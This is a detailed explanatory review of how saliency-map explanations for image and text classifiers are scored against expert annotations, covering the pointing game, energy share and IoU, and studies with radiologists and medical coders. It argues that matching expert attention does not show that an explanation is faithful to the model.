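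Overlap measures first turn the map into a region, usually by keeping only the highest-valued cells. Intersection over union (IoU) then divides the number of cells in both regions by the number in at least one. Rank accuracy, also from *CLEVR-XAI*, takes as many of the map's top cells as the specialist marked and reports the fraction that fall inside the marked region. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses this measure with outlines drawn by experts, and defines "quality" only as agreement with the outline.

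Another version of IoU compares boxes. As Wang and colleagues describe it in their review, the tester keeps the cells above 20% of the map's maximum, draws a box around the largest connected patch and compares that box with the annotator's.

| Score | Calculation for the 16-cell map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | The peak of 6 is just outside the region | Miss |
| Pointing game with one cell of tolerance | The peak is next to the region | Hit |
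| Energy share | (3 + 2 + 2 + 1) / 20 | 0.40 |
| Weighting Game, region widened by one cell | 20 / 20 | 1.00 |
| Rank accuracy | 3 of the top 4 cells are inside | 0.75 |
| IoU of the top four cells | 3 shared cells / 5 cells in either region | 0.60 |
| IoU of the boxes | 4 shared cells / 6 cells in either box | 0.67 |

This map misses in the pointing game but comfortably passes the box test, since localisation tests often count an IoU of 0.5 as a success. The two rows with a widened region mean very little, because on such a small grid one extra cell in every direction covers the whole picture and no map could fail. Real pictures are much larger than the margin, but the margin still makes small objects somewhat easier to hit.

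### What each score leaves out

The pointing game depends on a single point, so it can't distinguish a compact map from one that spreads over the whole picture. Raatikainen and Rahtu show two maps that count as hits, one for "zebra" with 61.6% of its weight on the zebras and one for "person" with only 14.7% on the people. Their maps for "horse" and "boat" just miss, even though 64.6% and 52.6% of the weight is in the right place.

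*G-CAME* reports a similar gap for D-RISE, a method that hides random parts of a picture from an object detector. D-RISE put its highest point inside the right box 86% of the time but only 18.4% of its weight there. G-CAME scored 98% and more than 65%, so the two methods differ much more in energy share than in the pointing game.

The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. When Raatikainen and Rahtu explained ResNet-50 on COCO pictures, Ablation-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, scored higher than guided backpropagation in the pointing game (29.3% to 25.9%) but lower in the Weighting Game (21.1% to 24.5%).

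Some maps have no single highest point. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, look for the region of a given size that best preserves the network's score, and label each pixel as in or out of it. To play the pointing game, they had to add up masks of several sizes and blur the result.

Energy share avoids this problem but does not measure how much of the region the map covers. A map with all its weight on the tip of a zebra's tail would get a perfect 1.00. The score also depends on where the scale starts. *BSED* (2023) compares methods that can give negative scores, so it rescales every map to run from 0 to 1 before it computes the share. Rescaling the 16-cell map this way would first subtract the lowest weight, 0.5, from every cell. The region would then hold 6 of the remaining 12 units, and its share would rise from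 0.40 to 0.50, although the cells would still rank in the same order.

IoU rewards coverage, so it can rank methods differently from the pointing game. Zhang and colleagues also ran a box test on ImageNet, counting an error when the IoU was below 0.5. Contrastive excitation backprop, which had won their pointing game, made errors on 57.0% of the pictures, compared with 38.7% for the plain version without the subtraction. They explain that the contrastive version usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object. This helps it in the pointing game but hurts it when the target is the whole object. Neither test shows which version describes the network better.

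IoU also ignores the weights after applying the cut, so the 6 in the example counts the same as a 2. The evaluator has to choose the cut, which Zhang and colleagues tuned separately for each method. The best value was five times the map's mean for gradients but equal to the mean for LRP. Using a single cut for all methods would have caused part of the difference in their scores.

### Large objects and coarse maps

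A uniform map, which gives every pixel the same weight, contains no information, but its energy share equals the fraction of the picture that the region covers. In the 16-cell example that fraction is 4/16, or 0.25, so the real map's 0.40 is 1.6 times the uniform map's score. If the specialist had marked half the picture, a score of 0.40 would be lower than the uniform map's 0.50.

The *Score-CAM* experiments partly dealt with this by leaving out pictures in which the object filled more than half the frame, which are common in ImageNet. On 500 of the remaining pictures, the energy share was 63.7% for Score-CAM, 48.1% for Grad-CAM and 36.3% for RISE, which hides random parts of the picture. The comparison did not include a blank map, which would have scored about the same as RISE if the boxes covered 36% of the frame on average.

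Small objects pull the score down for the same reason. Grad-CAM maps of ResNet-50 scored 30.5% in the Weighting Game overall, but 11.9% on objects that covered less than a tenth of the picture. This doesn't show that the maps are worse on small objects, since a blank map would also have scored under about 10% on them.

Coarse maps are at a disadvantage on small targets. A map has one value for each cell of the network layer it comes from, so it can't show anything finer than a cell. On a 7-by-7 grid, one cell is about 2% of the picture, which is as large as some tumours. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, combined maps from finer and coarser layers and tested them on brain scans and on PASCAL VOC. This raised pointing-game accuracy by 21 points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest. They argue from geometry that finer layers add little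 once the target is larger than about four cells. So a map may miss a small lesion that the network did use, because the grid is too coarse to show it.

Another way to deal with the target's size and position is to construct the test image. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) describes the grid pointing game, in which researchers arrange pictures of different classes in an n × n grid and generate a map for one class. The score is the share of the map's positive weight that falls in that class's tile. Nobody has to mark a region, every target is the same size, and a map that spreads positive weight evenly always scores 1/n².

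The test still assumes that the network uses no evidence for a class from the other tiles. Researchers try to ensure this by using pictures that the network classifies confidently, but the assumption can fail. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* gives an example with two dogs in different tiles, where the features of one dog changed the network's score for the other. A map for one dog's class loses marks if it puts weight on the other dog, even though the map may well be faithful to the network.

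*How to Probe* (2025) uses the same game for a different purpose, to compare models trained in different ways. It scores each model on 500 three-by-three grids, where a blank map would score 1/9. The comparison only works if one trusts the attribution method.

### Shared Interest

An average score hides the individual cases, which are often what a developer or doctor wants to see. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, use overlap to sort a model's decisions into groups that a person can look through. They call the set of features that the annotator marked G and the set that the saliency map picks out S, and compute IoU together with two other ratios:

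ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|

saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

Ground truth coverage is high when the map includes most of what the annotator marked, and saliency coverage is high when the map includes little else. Boggust and colleagues combine these scores with whether the model's answer was right, which gives eight patterns. Their examples use ImageNet pictures, with object boxes as the marked region G and LIME explanations as the map S.

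| Agreement | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | *Human aligned*: a trailer truck, from nearly the whole truck | *Confuser*: a moped that the model calls a motor scooter |
| High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | *Sufficient subset*: a tractor, from its tyre | *Insufficient subset*: a shopping cart that the model calls a whippet, from the faces of two dogs inside it |
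| Low IoU | *Sufficient context*: a snowmobile, from a helmet | *Distractor*: a moped that the model calls a church, from a church in the background |
| High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | *Context dependent*: a streetcar, from the streetcar and its tracks | *Context confusion*: a trailer truck that the model calls a harvester, partly from the field beside it |

The three scores are only informative together. A map that highlights a tenth of an object and nothing else has an IoU of 0.1, but so can a map that lies mostly on the background. Saliency coverage distinguishes them because only the first map scores 1.

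The patterns also depend on the rule for turning a map into a set. Boggust and colleagues kept the top five image segments for LIME, and for gradient maps they kept everything more than one standard deviation above the mean. A single map's scores can change a lot with the rule, although they consider the approach robust to this choice. In the 16-cell example, the standard-deviation rule keeps only the two cells with values 6 and 3. IoU falls from 0.60 to 0.20 and ground truth coverage from 0.75 to 0.25, so the map no longer looks roughly human aligned.

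Boggust and colleagues tried the tool with a dermatologist, who spent half an hour examining a model that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign. The model had a balanced accuracy of 0.822, and G was the outline of the lesion. The human-aligned cases built some trust ("obviously it does a pretty good job"). In the context-dependent cases, the model had also used the skin around the lesion. The dermatologist found these especially interesting because cancerous cells can lie beyond the pigmented edge, and the model might be picking up changes that doctors miss.

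In the sufficient-context and distractor cases, LIME instead highlighted skin at the edge of the picture, or artefacts that appeared only in this dataset's benign images. The dermatologist could tolerate a few such cases but not as many as the tool showed, and concluded, "I would discard the model."

In both groups the map went outside the outline. Using medical knowledge that the scores don't contain, the dermatologist took this as a possible discovery in one group and as a reason to reject the model in the other. The verdict also relied on LIME having described the model correctly, which nobody checked in the session. With one dermatologist and no comparison group, we can't tell from this case whether scores like these predict how much an explanation helps its users.

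A low score can also mean that the annotation is wrong. Boggust and colleagues gave the tool to a researcher who had helped develop another attribution method and had tested that method on beer reviews, in which annotators had marked the sentences about the beer's appearance. The researcher looked at reviews where the model was right but the highlighted words lay entirely outside the marked sentences. Some of these reviews had incomplete or incorrect markings, which the researcher had not noticed in the original analysis.

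## Domain experts as the standard of comparison

Almost anyone can draw a box around a zebra, but it takes a specialist to outline a collapsed lung or find the passage in a hospital record that justifies a billing code. In their lecture slides *Evaluating XAI*, Covert and Lee (2022) list genes that biologists already link to a disease and doctors' annotations of medical images as possible references for testing explanations. They consider doctors' annotations probably trustworthy and those of paid crowd workers less so. But they warn that any such reference reflects what people currently know, so the comparison penalises a model that has found a new and legitimate signal.

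Experts also disagree with each other, and what they mark depends on their instructions. Both facts affect how high a saliency map can score.

### Seven saliency methods and five radiologists

Covert and Lee's example is a radiology benchmark in which researchers compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on chest X-rays. The test set contained 668 X-rays from 500 patients in CheXpert, a public collection. To create the reference, two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, wherever they were present.

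Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The researchers scored their answers against the reference in the same way as the saliency maps. These scores gave a human benchmark for how closely one specialist matches another.

The maps came from Grad-CAM, two related methods (Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM), Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion. The researchers applied them to networks that classify chest X-rays and scored them by IoU and hit rate. For IoU, an automatic threshold turned each map into a region. The hit rate is the same measure as the pointing game, and the researchers compared the score for the map's highest point with the score for the point that the radiologists had chosen. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven but still fell well short of the radiologists.

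| Grad-CAM compared with the radiologists | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ten findings | 24% lower | 29% lower |
| Findings on which it was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings on which it was significantly better | 2 | 0 |
| Lung lesions, the finding with the largest gap | 76% lower | 66% lower |

The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, such as pacemakers, tubes and other support devices. The network detected these devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.969 (the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with a device above a random one without). Yet Grad-CAM's highest point landed on the device only 35.5% of the time, and the IoU was 0.163. Coarse maps are probably part of the reason, since the researchers had to stretch Grad-CAM's grid of 14 by 14 cells over images about 2,000 pixels wide. They concede that they can't tell whether the network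 or the saliency method is responsible for a poor score.

Grad-CAM's two wins are also less impressive than they look. It beat the radiologists' IoU by 128% on consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Since IoU cannot exceed 1, the radiologists' own score must have been below 0.44. Grad-CAM had no significant advantage in hit rate, so the radiologists probably agreed on roughly where the consolidation was but not on where it ended. The researchers point out that people may agree on how to outline a cat, but radiologists use clinical discretion to decide where a disease stops, and institutions may teach this differently.

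### The best attainable score

Disagreement of this kind limits the average score any map can achieve. Suppose one specialist marks cells 1 to 4 in a row of six and another marks cells 3 to 6. Their IoU is 2/6, or 0.33. A map identical to the first specialist's region scores 1 against that specialist and 0.33 against the other, for an average of 0.67. A map of all six cells scores 0.67 against both, and no map has a higher average. An average of 0.67 is therefore the best possible result here, although it would look mediocre to someone who expected a maximum of 1.

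In the chest X-ray benchmark, the radiologists' highest IoU on any finding was 0.72, for an enlarged heart. Their hit rate exceeded 0.9 on four of the ten findings. Without a human benchmark, a reader couldn't know that an IoU of 0.5 would be rather poor for an enlarged heart but better than the radiologists' own score for consolidation.

### The distal myopathy study

In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of expert can matter even more than the choice of attribution method. They studied distal myopathy, a group of genetic muscle diseases, and trained a network on 1,371 MRI scans, in which affected muscle often looks unusually bright. The network combines features of the whole image with features of small patches, and a component called an attention gate learns which locations to emphasise.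 The network classified about 95% of the scans correctly.

The researchers had reference outlines for only five images, all drawn by one senior radiologist. They compared ten kinds of saliency map on energy share and rank accuracy, which they call coherence scores. The best map, from the attention gate, averaged 0.298 for energy share and 0.391 for rank accuracy. One image raised the energy share average considerably by scoring 0.80, while the other four averaged only 0.17. On a public collection of breast ultrasound images, which has an outline for every picture, the same kind of map scored lower, with an energy share of 0.114 and a rank accuracy of 0.151.

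Seven radiologists, with one to nine years of experience, then marked the same five muscle images using their own clinical judgment. Although the map and the network stayed the same, the map's average energy share across the images ranged from 0.03 with one radiologist's marks to 0.41 with another's. On the image with the best score, it was 0.84 with one radiologist's marks and zero with another's.

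The map had a higher rank accuracy than five of the seven radiologists when scored against the senior radiologist's outlines. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues think this suggests that the map may pick out the most important spot better than most individual annotators. But the result may well come from the measure, because rank accuracy needs a ranking of the pixels and a radiologist's outline doesn't provide one. Someone who marked a quarter of the diseased area, and nothing outside it, would have a perfect energy share but could get a rank accuracy of only about 0.25. One radiologist had an energy share of 0.97 and a rank accuracy of 0.25.

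The researchers conclude that a gap persists between machine and human reasoning, since networks detect recurring low-level patterns while radiologists draw on knowledge of anatomy. They also argue that nobody should treat human explanations as the correct answer for an AI explanation, because humans and networks reason from different knowledge, and that coherence alone is not enough to evaluate an explanation.

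The second conclusion is easier to accept than the first. The supposed gap in reasoning depends on the maps being faithful, and another test in the study casts doubt on that. The network's confidence changed by almost the same amount, on average, whether the researchers blurred the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels first. The radiologists could see only that the maps were too broad and often highlighted the wrong places. Five of them said they distrusted the model, and the other two leaned that way.

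### Looking, marking and citing

A radiologist looks at many parts of an X-ray, marks a few of them as abnormal, and may give a reason that neither their gaze nor their marks show. For example, radiologists detect air around a collapsed lung partly by noticing that the normal pattern of lung tissue is missing near the edge of the chest. An outline can show where the air is, but not that the missing pattern helped the radiologist detect it.

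Gaze is the most appealing record to use because experts produce it without extra work. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used eye-tracking data from five radiologists who had each read the same 91 chest X-rays. The researchers expected gaze and saliency maps to differ, because a radiologist has to inspect areas that turn out to be healthy, while a saliency map should highlight only areas where a change would affect the output.

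On average, one radiologist's gaze map had a correlation of 0.632 with the combined map of the other four. A plain outline of the lungs and the area between them did just as well, at 0.637, because everyone spends most of the time looking there. The best Grad-CAM map scored 0.437. The researchers corrected for this shared habit by subtracting each map's correlation with the average gaze over all the X-rays:

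corrected score = r(map, gaze on this X-ray) − r(map, average gaze)

The lung outline now scored −0.187, the fifth radiologist 0.028 and the best Grad-CAM map 0.029. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can resemble a radiologist's gaze as much as another radiologist's gaze does. That is true on this measure, but 0.028 is barely above zero and so is easy to match. The radiologists had little in common beyond looking at the lungs and heart. On a second corrected measure, where chance is 0.5, the radiologists scored 0.558 and Grad-CAM 0.529.

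The winning Grad-CAM map averaged the maps for all 14 labels the network could assign, including diseases the patient didn't have. This matched radiologists' gaze better than combining only the maps for the predicted labels, probably because radiologists search for every disease. Such a map may be a decent model of how radiologists search, but it doesn't explain any particular diagnosis.

*From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography* (Lee, Go and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the places radiologists look at differ from the regions they mark. It uses 987 cases in which a radiologist had dictated a finding and drawn one or more ellipses around it. In 99.5% of cases, the radiologist had looked inside the marked region at least once. The table shows how often the peaks of various maps fell inside that region.

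| Map | Peak inside the marked region |
|---|---|
| All gaze during the reading | 40.6% |
| Usual location of that finding, without any gaze | 50.4% |
| Gaze from 1.5 seconds before the sentence naming the finding until its end | 62.1% |
| The same gaze, combined with the usual location and words such as "left" or "upper" | 79.2% |

In the pointing game, a saliency map that perfectly copied the radiologist's gaze would therefore miss the marked region more often than it hit it. This is partly because one reading may cover several findings, so the place the radiologist looked at most may belong to a different finding. Lee and colleagues add that the ellipses record location only coarsely and don't show what the radiologist was thinking at each glance.

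Gaze also varies with expertise. In *AutoSIGHT*, Dowling, Porubcin and Czajka (2025) tracked the eyes of 6 experts and 53 non-experts who judged whether pictures of irises were normal or showed disease, a fake eye or some other abnormality. The experts looked at more points, which were closer together, and spent less time on each. They averaged 46 correct answers out of 54, compared with 38 for the non-experts, though some non-experts performed like experts for long stretches. A gaze map from annotators with different levels of expertise may thus combine different ways of examining a picture.

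Participants in the iris experiment first gave their decision and then explained it aloud while still looking at the picture. Dowling and colleagues trained a classifier to tell experts from non-experts using five seconds of gaze. When they left out the explaining phase, its average AUROC rose from 0.694 to 0.751. The rise is small compared with the variation between runs, but the classifier's scores for the experts' gaze also differed significantly between the two phases. This suggests that asking experts to show what they used may change where they look.

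Written instructions can distort marks in a more obvious way. Dowling and colleagues criticise an earlier procedure that told annotators to mark five regions supporting each decision. An annotator who had relied on only two would have had to invent three more, and one who had relied on seven would have had to leave two out.

Some papers from 2026 still treat agreement about location as agreement about reasoning. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) presents a chest X-ray vision-language model trained partly on radiologists' gaze. It describes the model's predicted gaze maps as evidence of "expert-like visual attention", and its Grad-CAM maps for two diseases as consistent with experts' diagnostic reasoning. Agreement between the predicted and real gaze maps shows that the model can predict where radiologists look, but not that its diagnoses depend on those places.

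Experts may not share a single pattern for an explanation to match. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) compares the eye movements of five radiologists who read the same 41 X-rays. It reports average correlations between radiologists of 0.55 for horizontal movements and 0.58 for vertical movements, and calls this moderate agreement.

### Evidence passages in medical coding

Medical coders read a patient's record and assign standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, mostly for billing. They have to cite their reasons, and coding software must likewise support each code with text. In *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) had professional coders highlight the evidence for their codes in hospital records. A team specialising in inpatient coding marked sufficient evidence, meaning enough to justify the code, while a team specialising in doctors' fees marked complete evidence, meaning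 every passage that supports the code.

Two coders from each team first worked independently on the same three patients' records. Their agreement was 0.53 for sufficient evidence and 0.24 for complete evidence, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They then reviewed each other's work, with a supervisor settling remaining disputes, and agreement rose to 0.97 and 0.96. The initial disagreements often came from marking the same or similar evidence in different parts of the record. In other cases, one coder had included optional codes that the other had left out. One of the coders marking complete evidence also lacked experience.

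A saliency map gets no such review. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) note in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* that if a record mentions hypertension several times, the coder may have marked only the first mention. A model that relied on the second would score lower, although that evidence is just as good. This may be one reason even their best explanations had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only about 43%.

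*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at the mismatches. The best model highlighted at least one correct word or word fragment in roughly 80% of cases, but exact matches were much rarer. Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, read the cases with no overlap and judged that about half of the highlighted passages meant the same as the coder's, as with "obese" and "obesity".

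They also expected the sufficient evidence to be a subset of the complete evidence, but this was true for only 55 of the 331 codes that both teams had assigned in the same documents. The teams followed different coding rules, so the instruction may not be the only cause. Some marked passages would not justify the code by themselves. For a history of nicotine dependence, one coder had marked only "in the distant past", perhaps because the words about smoking were marked separately.

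Training a model on the passages experts cite doesn't necessarily teach it to use those passages. Edin and colleagues compared ordinary models with one trained to put its attention weights on the passages coders cited. The trained model's explanations matched the coders' passages better only when the attribution method relied on those weights. If the model had learned to use better evidence, explanations from other methods should have improved too. The researchers suspect that the training mainly corrected a weakness in attention-based explanations.

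### The FIX benchmark

Marking every input is expensive, and experts sometimes find it easier to say what a sensible feature would look like. For *The FIX Benchmark* (short for "Features Interpretable to eXperts"), Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) worked with specialists in cosmology, psychology and medicine to build six datasets on this basis. A single pixel or word seldom means much to a specialist, so FIX tests whether a method can group an input's pixels, words or moments in ways a specialist would recognise.

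Each proposed group g first receives an alignment score between 0 and 1. Where outlines are available, this is the group's IoU with the best-matching outline. Elsewhere it comes from a formula that the researchers developed with the experts. In maps of the matter in the universe, for example, a group scores highly if it contains only dense clusters or only empty voids. The score for the whole input is

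FIXScore = (1/d) Σᵢ (average alignment of the groups that contain feature i)

where d is the number of features. Suppose a surgical picture has ten cells. One group of four cells matches the liver exactly and scores 1. A second group of three cells contains the two cells of the gallbladder and scores 2/3, and a third group of three matches nothing. The FIXScore is (4 × 1 + 3 × 2/3 + 3 × 0) / 10 = 0.60. Averaging over features means that a method can't raise a perfect score by repeating the same good group.

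Jin and colleagues tested simple ways of forming groups, such as cutting a picture into squares, as well as methods that use neural networks. They included a baseline that puts the entire input into one group.

| Dataset | What makes a good group | Whole input as one group | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | One organ or structure | 0.469 | 0.368 |
| Chest X-rays | One anatomical structure | 0.215 | 0.342 |
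| Maps of cosmic matter | Only voids or only clusters | 0.549 | 0.562 |
| Supernovae | Times when brightness at one wavelength follows a straight line | 0.015 | 0.130 |
| Politeness | Words close to one category, such as apologising | 0.607 | 0.686 |
| Emotion | Words with related emotional content | 0.960 | 0.949 |

The researchers conclude that existing methods align poorly with expert knowledge. But the scores are hard to interpret, because the baseline scores highest on two of the datasets without dividing the input at all. On the surgical pictures, the baseline's score is the average share of the picture that the largest marked structure covers. On the maps of cosmic matter, random groups scored 0.551, almost as high as the best method.

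The experts' role also varies between datasets. Surgeons outlined the organs in the surgical images, but a pretrained model outlined the structures in the chest X-rays because the researchers couldn't find a dataset with both diagnoses and anatomical outlines. The researchers chose features that experts in each field generally accept and left conflicting opinions to future work, so FIX avoids the disagreements that appeared among the radiologists and coders.

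FIX also doesn't measure whether a model used the groups. Jin and colleagues give the example of the word "puppy", which may appear more often in joyful comments than in others. They don't want a method to extract it as a feature of joy, since a comment about a puppy can just as easily be angry or sad. But a classifier might still rely on the word, as the wolf classifier relied on snow.

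## Why matching expert attention is a strong assumption

Researchers often rank attribution methods by how well their maps match experts' marks, and treat the winner as the most accurate. They seldom write out the reasoning behind this, but it goes roughly as follows:

1. Experts rely on region R to answer a question.
2. The model answers the question correctly.
3. Therefore the model relies on R too.
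4. A faithful map highlights what the model relies on.
5. Therefore a faithful map highlights R, and the better of two maps is the one that highlights R more.

Statement 4 only defines faithfulness, and anyone with labelled test images can check statement 2. Statement 1 is weaker than it looks, because experts disagree and may not know which features they use. But the argument depends most on statement 3, the shared-feature assumption that a model which answers correctly uses the same features as a human expert.

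This does not follow from the first two statements. The experts' success shows that R contains enough information to answer the question, but the rest of the image may too. The inference would be sound if nothing outside R helped to predict the answer, because a model could then do better than guessing only by using R. Experimenters can arrange this by planting features, but it is a lot to expect of ordinary photographs and scans. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a set of brain scans for which earlier work had predicted the tumour type from information outside the tumour.

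A map can match expert attention without depending on the model. Suppose a model relies on the lungs in every X-ray. Printing the same outline of a pair of lungs on every image would give correct maps for this model, but the maps would be identical for a model that used something else. Choosing a method on models known to rely on what experts expect, then applying it to unfamiliar models, does not solve the problem, because the printed outline would get a perfect score during selection. The comparison with experts is only safe when someone already knows what the model relies on.

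### An X-ray model with two cues

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a network that learns to detect cancer from two sources of X-rays, a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The cancer centre stamps the time in the top-left corner of its images. Cancer is much more common among its patients, so the network may learn to use the timestamp, or it may ignore the timestamp and use only the medical signs. A map should highlight the timestamp only in the first case, and the network's accuracy may not reveal which case it is.

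To see how this affects a score, suppose a model classifies 100 X-rays correctly. In 60 of them it relies on the lungs, and in the other 40 it relies on a marker that one hospital prints in the corner. Radiologists have marked the lungs in all 100, and a map scores a hit when it highlights the lungs.

A perfectly faithful map highlights the lungs 60 times and the marker 40 times, so it scores 60%. A map that always highlights the lungs scores 100%, although it is wrong about 40 of the decisions. The hospital most needs to know about those 40, because the model may fail on X-rays without the marker.

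Each map in this example is either faithful or unfaithful, and highlights either the expected feature or the unexpected one. That gives four combinations.

| | Map highlights the lungs | Map highlights the marker |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful map** | The model used the lungs. Hit | The model used the marker. Miss |
| **Unfaithful map** | The model used the marker. Hit | The model used the lungs. Miss |

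The score depends only on whether an explanation highlights what experts expect (the column), while faithfulness depends on whether the model used what the explanation highlights (the row). A hit may be a correct or a false report that the model used the lungs, and a miss may be the discovery of a hospital marker or a plain mistake. The score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of hit or the two kinds of miss. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) gives an example of a false hit, in which an explanation highlights a cat although the model relied on the litter box.

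The same point can be put as a formula. Let q be the share of images in which the model relies on the experts' region. Let a be the map's hit rate on those images and b its hit rate on the others. Then

score = q·a + (1 − q)·b

but, if every map highlights one feature or the other,

share of maps that are right = q·a + (1 − q)·(1 − b)

A faithful map has a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores q. Every hit counted in b is an error that raises the score. The two formulas agree for all maps only when q = 1, which is the shared-feature assumption. A small departure from it is enough to rank an unfaithful map above a faithful one. If the model used the lungs in 95 of the 100 X-rays, the faithful map would score 95% and the printed outline would still score 100%.

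The problem lies in the choice of region, not in the formula. Zhou and colleagues use nearly the same formula as the energy share, dividing the absolute weight in a region by the total absolute weight. But their region consists of the features that the model is known to need, so a faithful map should score close to 1. When an expert marks the region instead, nobody knows what a faithful map should score.

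### The objection in the saliency literature

Researchers who use these scores often state the objection themselves. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) introduced D-RISE in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* and tested it with the pointing game, but they warned that such metrics assume the model uses only the object and not its context. They wrote that this assumption fails for a biased model, and that a faithful map should then highlight the context that matters.

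Petsiuk and colleagues had seen this in their own maps, where one detector used ski poles to find skis. When they averaged the maps for all the sinks it had found, the area above the sink stood out, and they realised that the detector had learned to use the tap, which the annotators had not labelled as part of the sink. They treated this as a discovery about the detector, although Zhang and colleagues had counted a similar map, which pointed to a tap, as a failure.

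Zhou and colleagues take a stricter view, that agreement with human judgement supports only the plausibility of an explanation, not its faithfulness. They apply this to text as well as images. A text model may match human accuracy by using grammatical quirks that no annotator would think to mark, and a faithful explanation of it would then disagree with the annotators. They also question a popular argument for SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. The argument is that its maps are cleaner and easier to read than plain gradients, but it isn't clear that a map of a network's decision should be smooth.

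Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) reject the approach outright in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Citing research on shortcuts, they write that scoring maps against annotations assumes the classifier relies on human-like features, and that this assumption "turns out to be erroneous". That is too sweeping a claim about all classifiers, since some may well use the features people use. But a test of explanations needs the assumption to hold for the particular model being tested, and researchers can't assume it does without checking.

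Researchers still make this assumption. *Explaining What Machines See*, the 2025 survey of explanations for object detectors, treats a higher energy share as a sign that an explanation is more faithful. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) is more careful. It uses "alignment" only for the spatial match between a map and a chosen reference under a stated measure. It accepts a high score as a low-effort proxy for coherence with experts' annotations, but not as proof that the explanation is faithful or useful, or that the model's prediction is correct.

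Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, who also tested maps on brain scans in 2026, make the same point about tumours. If a classifier relies on the area around a tumour, even a faithful map will score lower.

### A possible case in brain scans

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues think they may have found such a classifier. Their network sorted MRI slices into three types of tumour and a tumour-free class with 97.9% accuracy. Its F1 score was 0.97 for both gliomas and meningiomas. The two types also take up similar amounts of the image, on average 3.9% and 4.7%. Yet the maps matched the outlines of meningiomas far better than those of gliomas.

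The researchers measured this with "lift", the energy share divided by the fraction of the image that the tumour covers. A uniform map has a lift of 1. Their own method had a median lift of 4.20 on meningiomas and 1.73 on gliomas.

They attribute the gap to the biology of the tumours. A meningioma is a compact mass with sharp edges, so most of the evidence for it lies inside the outline. A glioma grows into the surrounding brain, causes swelling and pushes other tissue aside. The swelling and displacement are real effects of the disease, so a classifier could reasonably use them. Because they lie outside the outline, a faithful map would then score badly even though the network had made no mistake.

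Other results in the same study weaken this plausible explanation. The researchers also randomised the network's final classifying layer and measured how similar each map remained to the original. A map that explains why the network chose "glioma" should change a great deal after this. The table compares these similarities with the pointing-game scores for each type of tumour.

| Map | Hits on meningiomas | Hits on gliomas | Similarity after randomising the final layer |
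|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM (the researchers' method) | 75.1% | 23.6% | 0.28 |
| Grad-CAM | 46.9% | 9.4% | 0.33 |
| LayerCAM | 57.7% | 20.1% | 0.92 |
| Eigen-CAM | 23.3% | 6.3% | 1.00 |

The LayerCAM and Eigen-CAM maps barely changed, so they contain little information about how the network told one tumour from another. They still hit meningiomas about three times as often as gliomas, so some of the gap must come from something other than the evidence behind the network's decision. A compact, evenly bright mass may simply produce strong activity in the network whatever the final layer does with it. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues write that the difference "must originate in the evidence the classifier uses", but these results don't support so strong a claim. A more direct test would be to alter the tissue around the tumours and see whether the network's score for "glioma" falls.

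### Comparing methods on the same model

One defence of the scores is that they can still rank methods correctly despite these problems, because every method in a comparison explains the same model on the same images. If the model relies on a hospital marker in 40 X-rays, every faithful method is marked wrong on those 40. All the scores will be too low, but the order may still be right. *Ablation Path Saliency* makes a modest version of this claim. It recommends the pointing game for comparing different settings of one method, since a score over many images is more representative than a few examples, but it calls the best-scoring settings only a reasonable starting point.

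In the formula, the defence is that q is the same for every method. That is true, but b can still differ. Here are two methods applied to the X-ray model, with q = 0.6.

| | Hit rate when the model used the lungs (a) | Hit rate when it used the marker (b) | Score | Maps that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 58% | 90% |
| Method B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 89% | 65% |

Method B wins easily because it keeps highlighting the lungs when the model has stopped using them. The ranking is reliable only if the methods are about equally likely to highlight the expected region by mistake. But attribution methods differ in how likely they are to do this, since some tend to highlight the edges of objects or the middle of the picture.

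The pointing game sometimes ranks methods in the same order as tests that don't use annotations. Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE, plain gradients and Grad-CAM on YOLOv3, an object detector. In the pointing game, with boxes as the target, D-RISE hit 97% of the time, gradients 73% and Grad-CAM 52%. They also measured how the detector's output changed in two other tests, one that deletes pixels in the order the map ranks them and one that restores them in that order. Both tests ranked the three methods in the same order as the pointing game.

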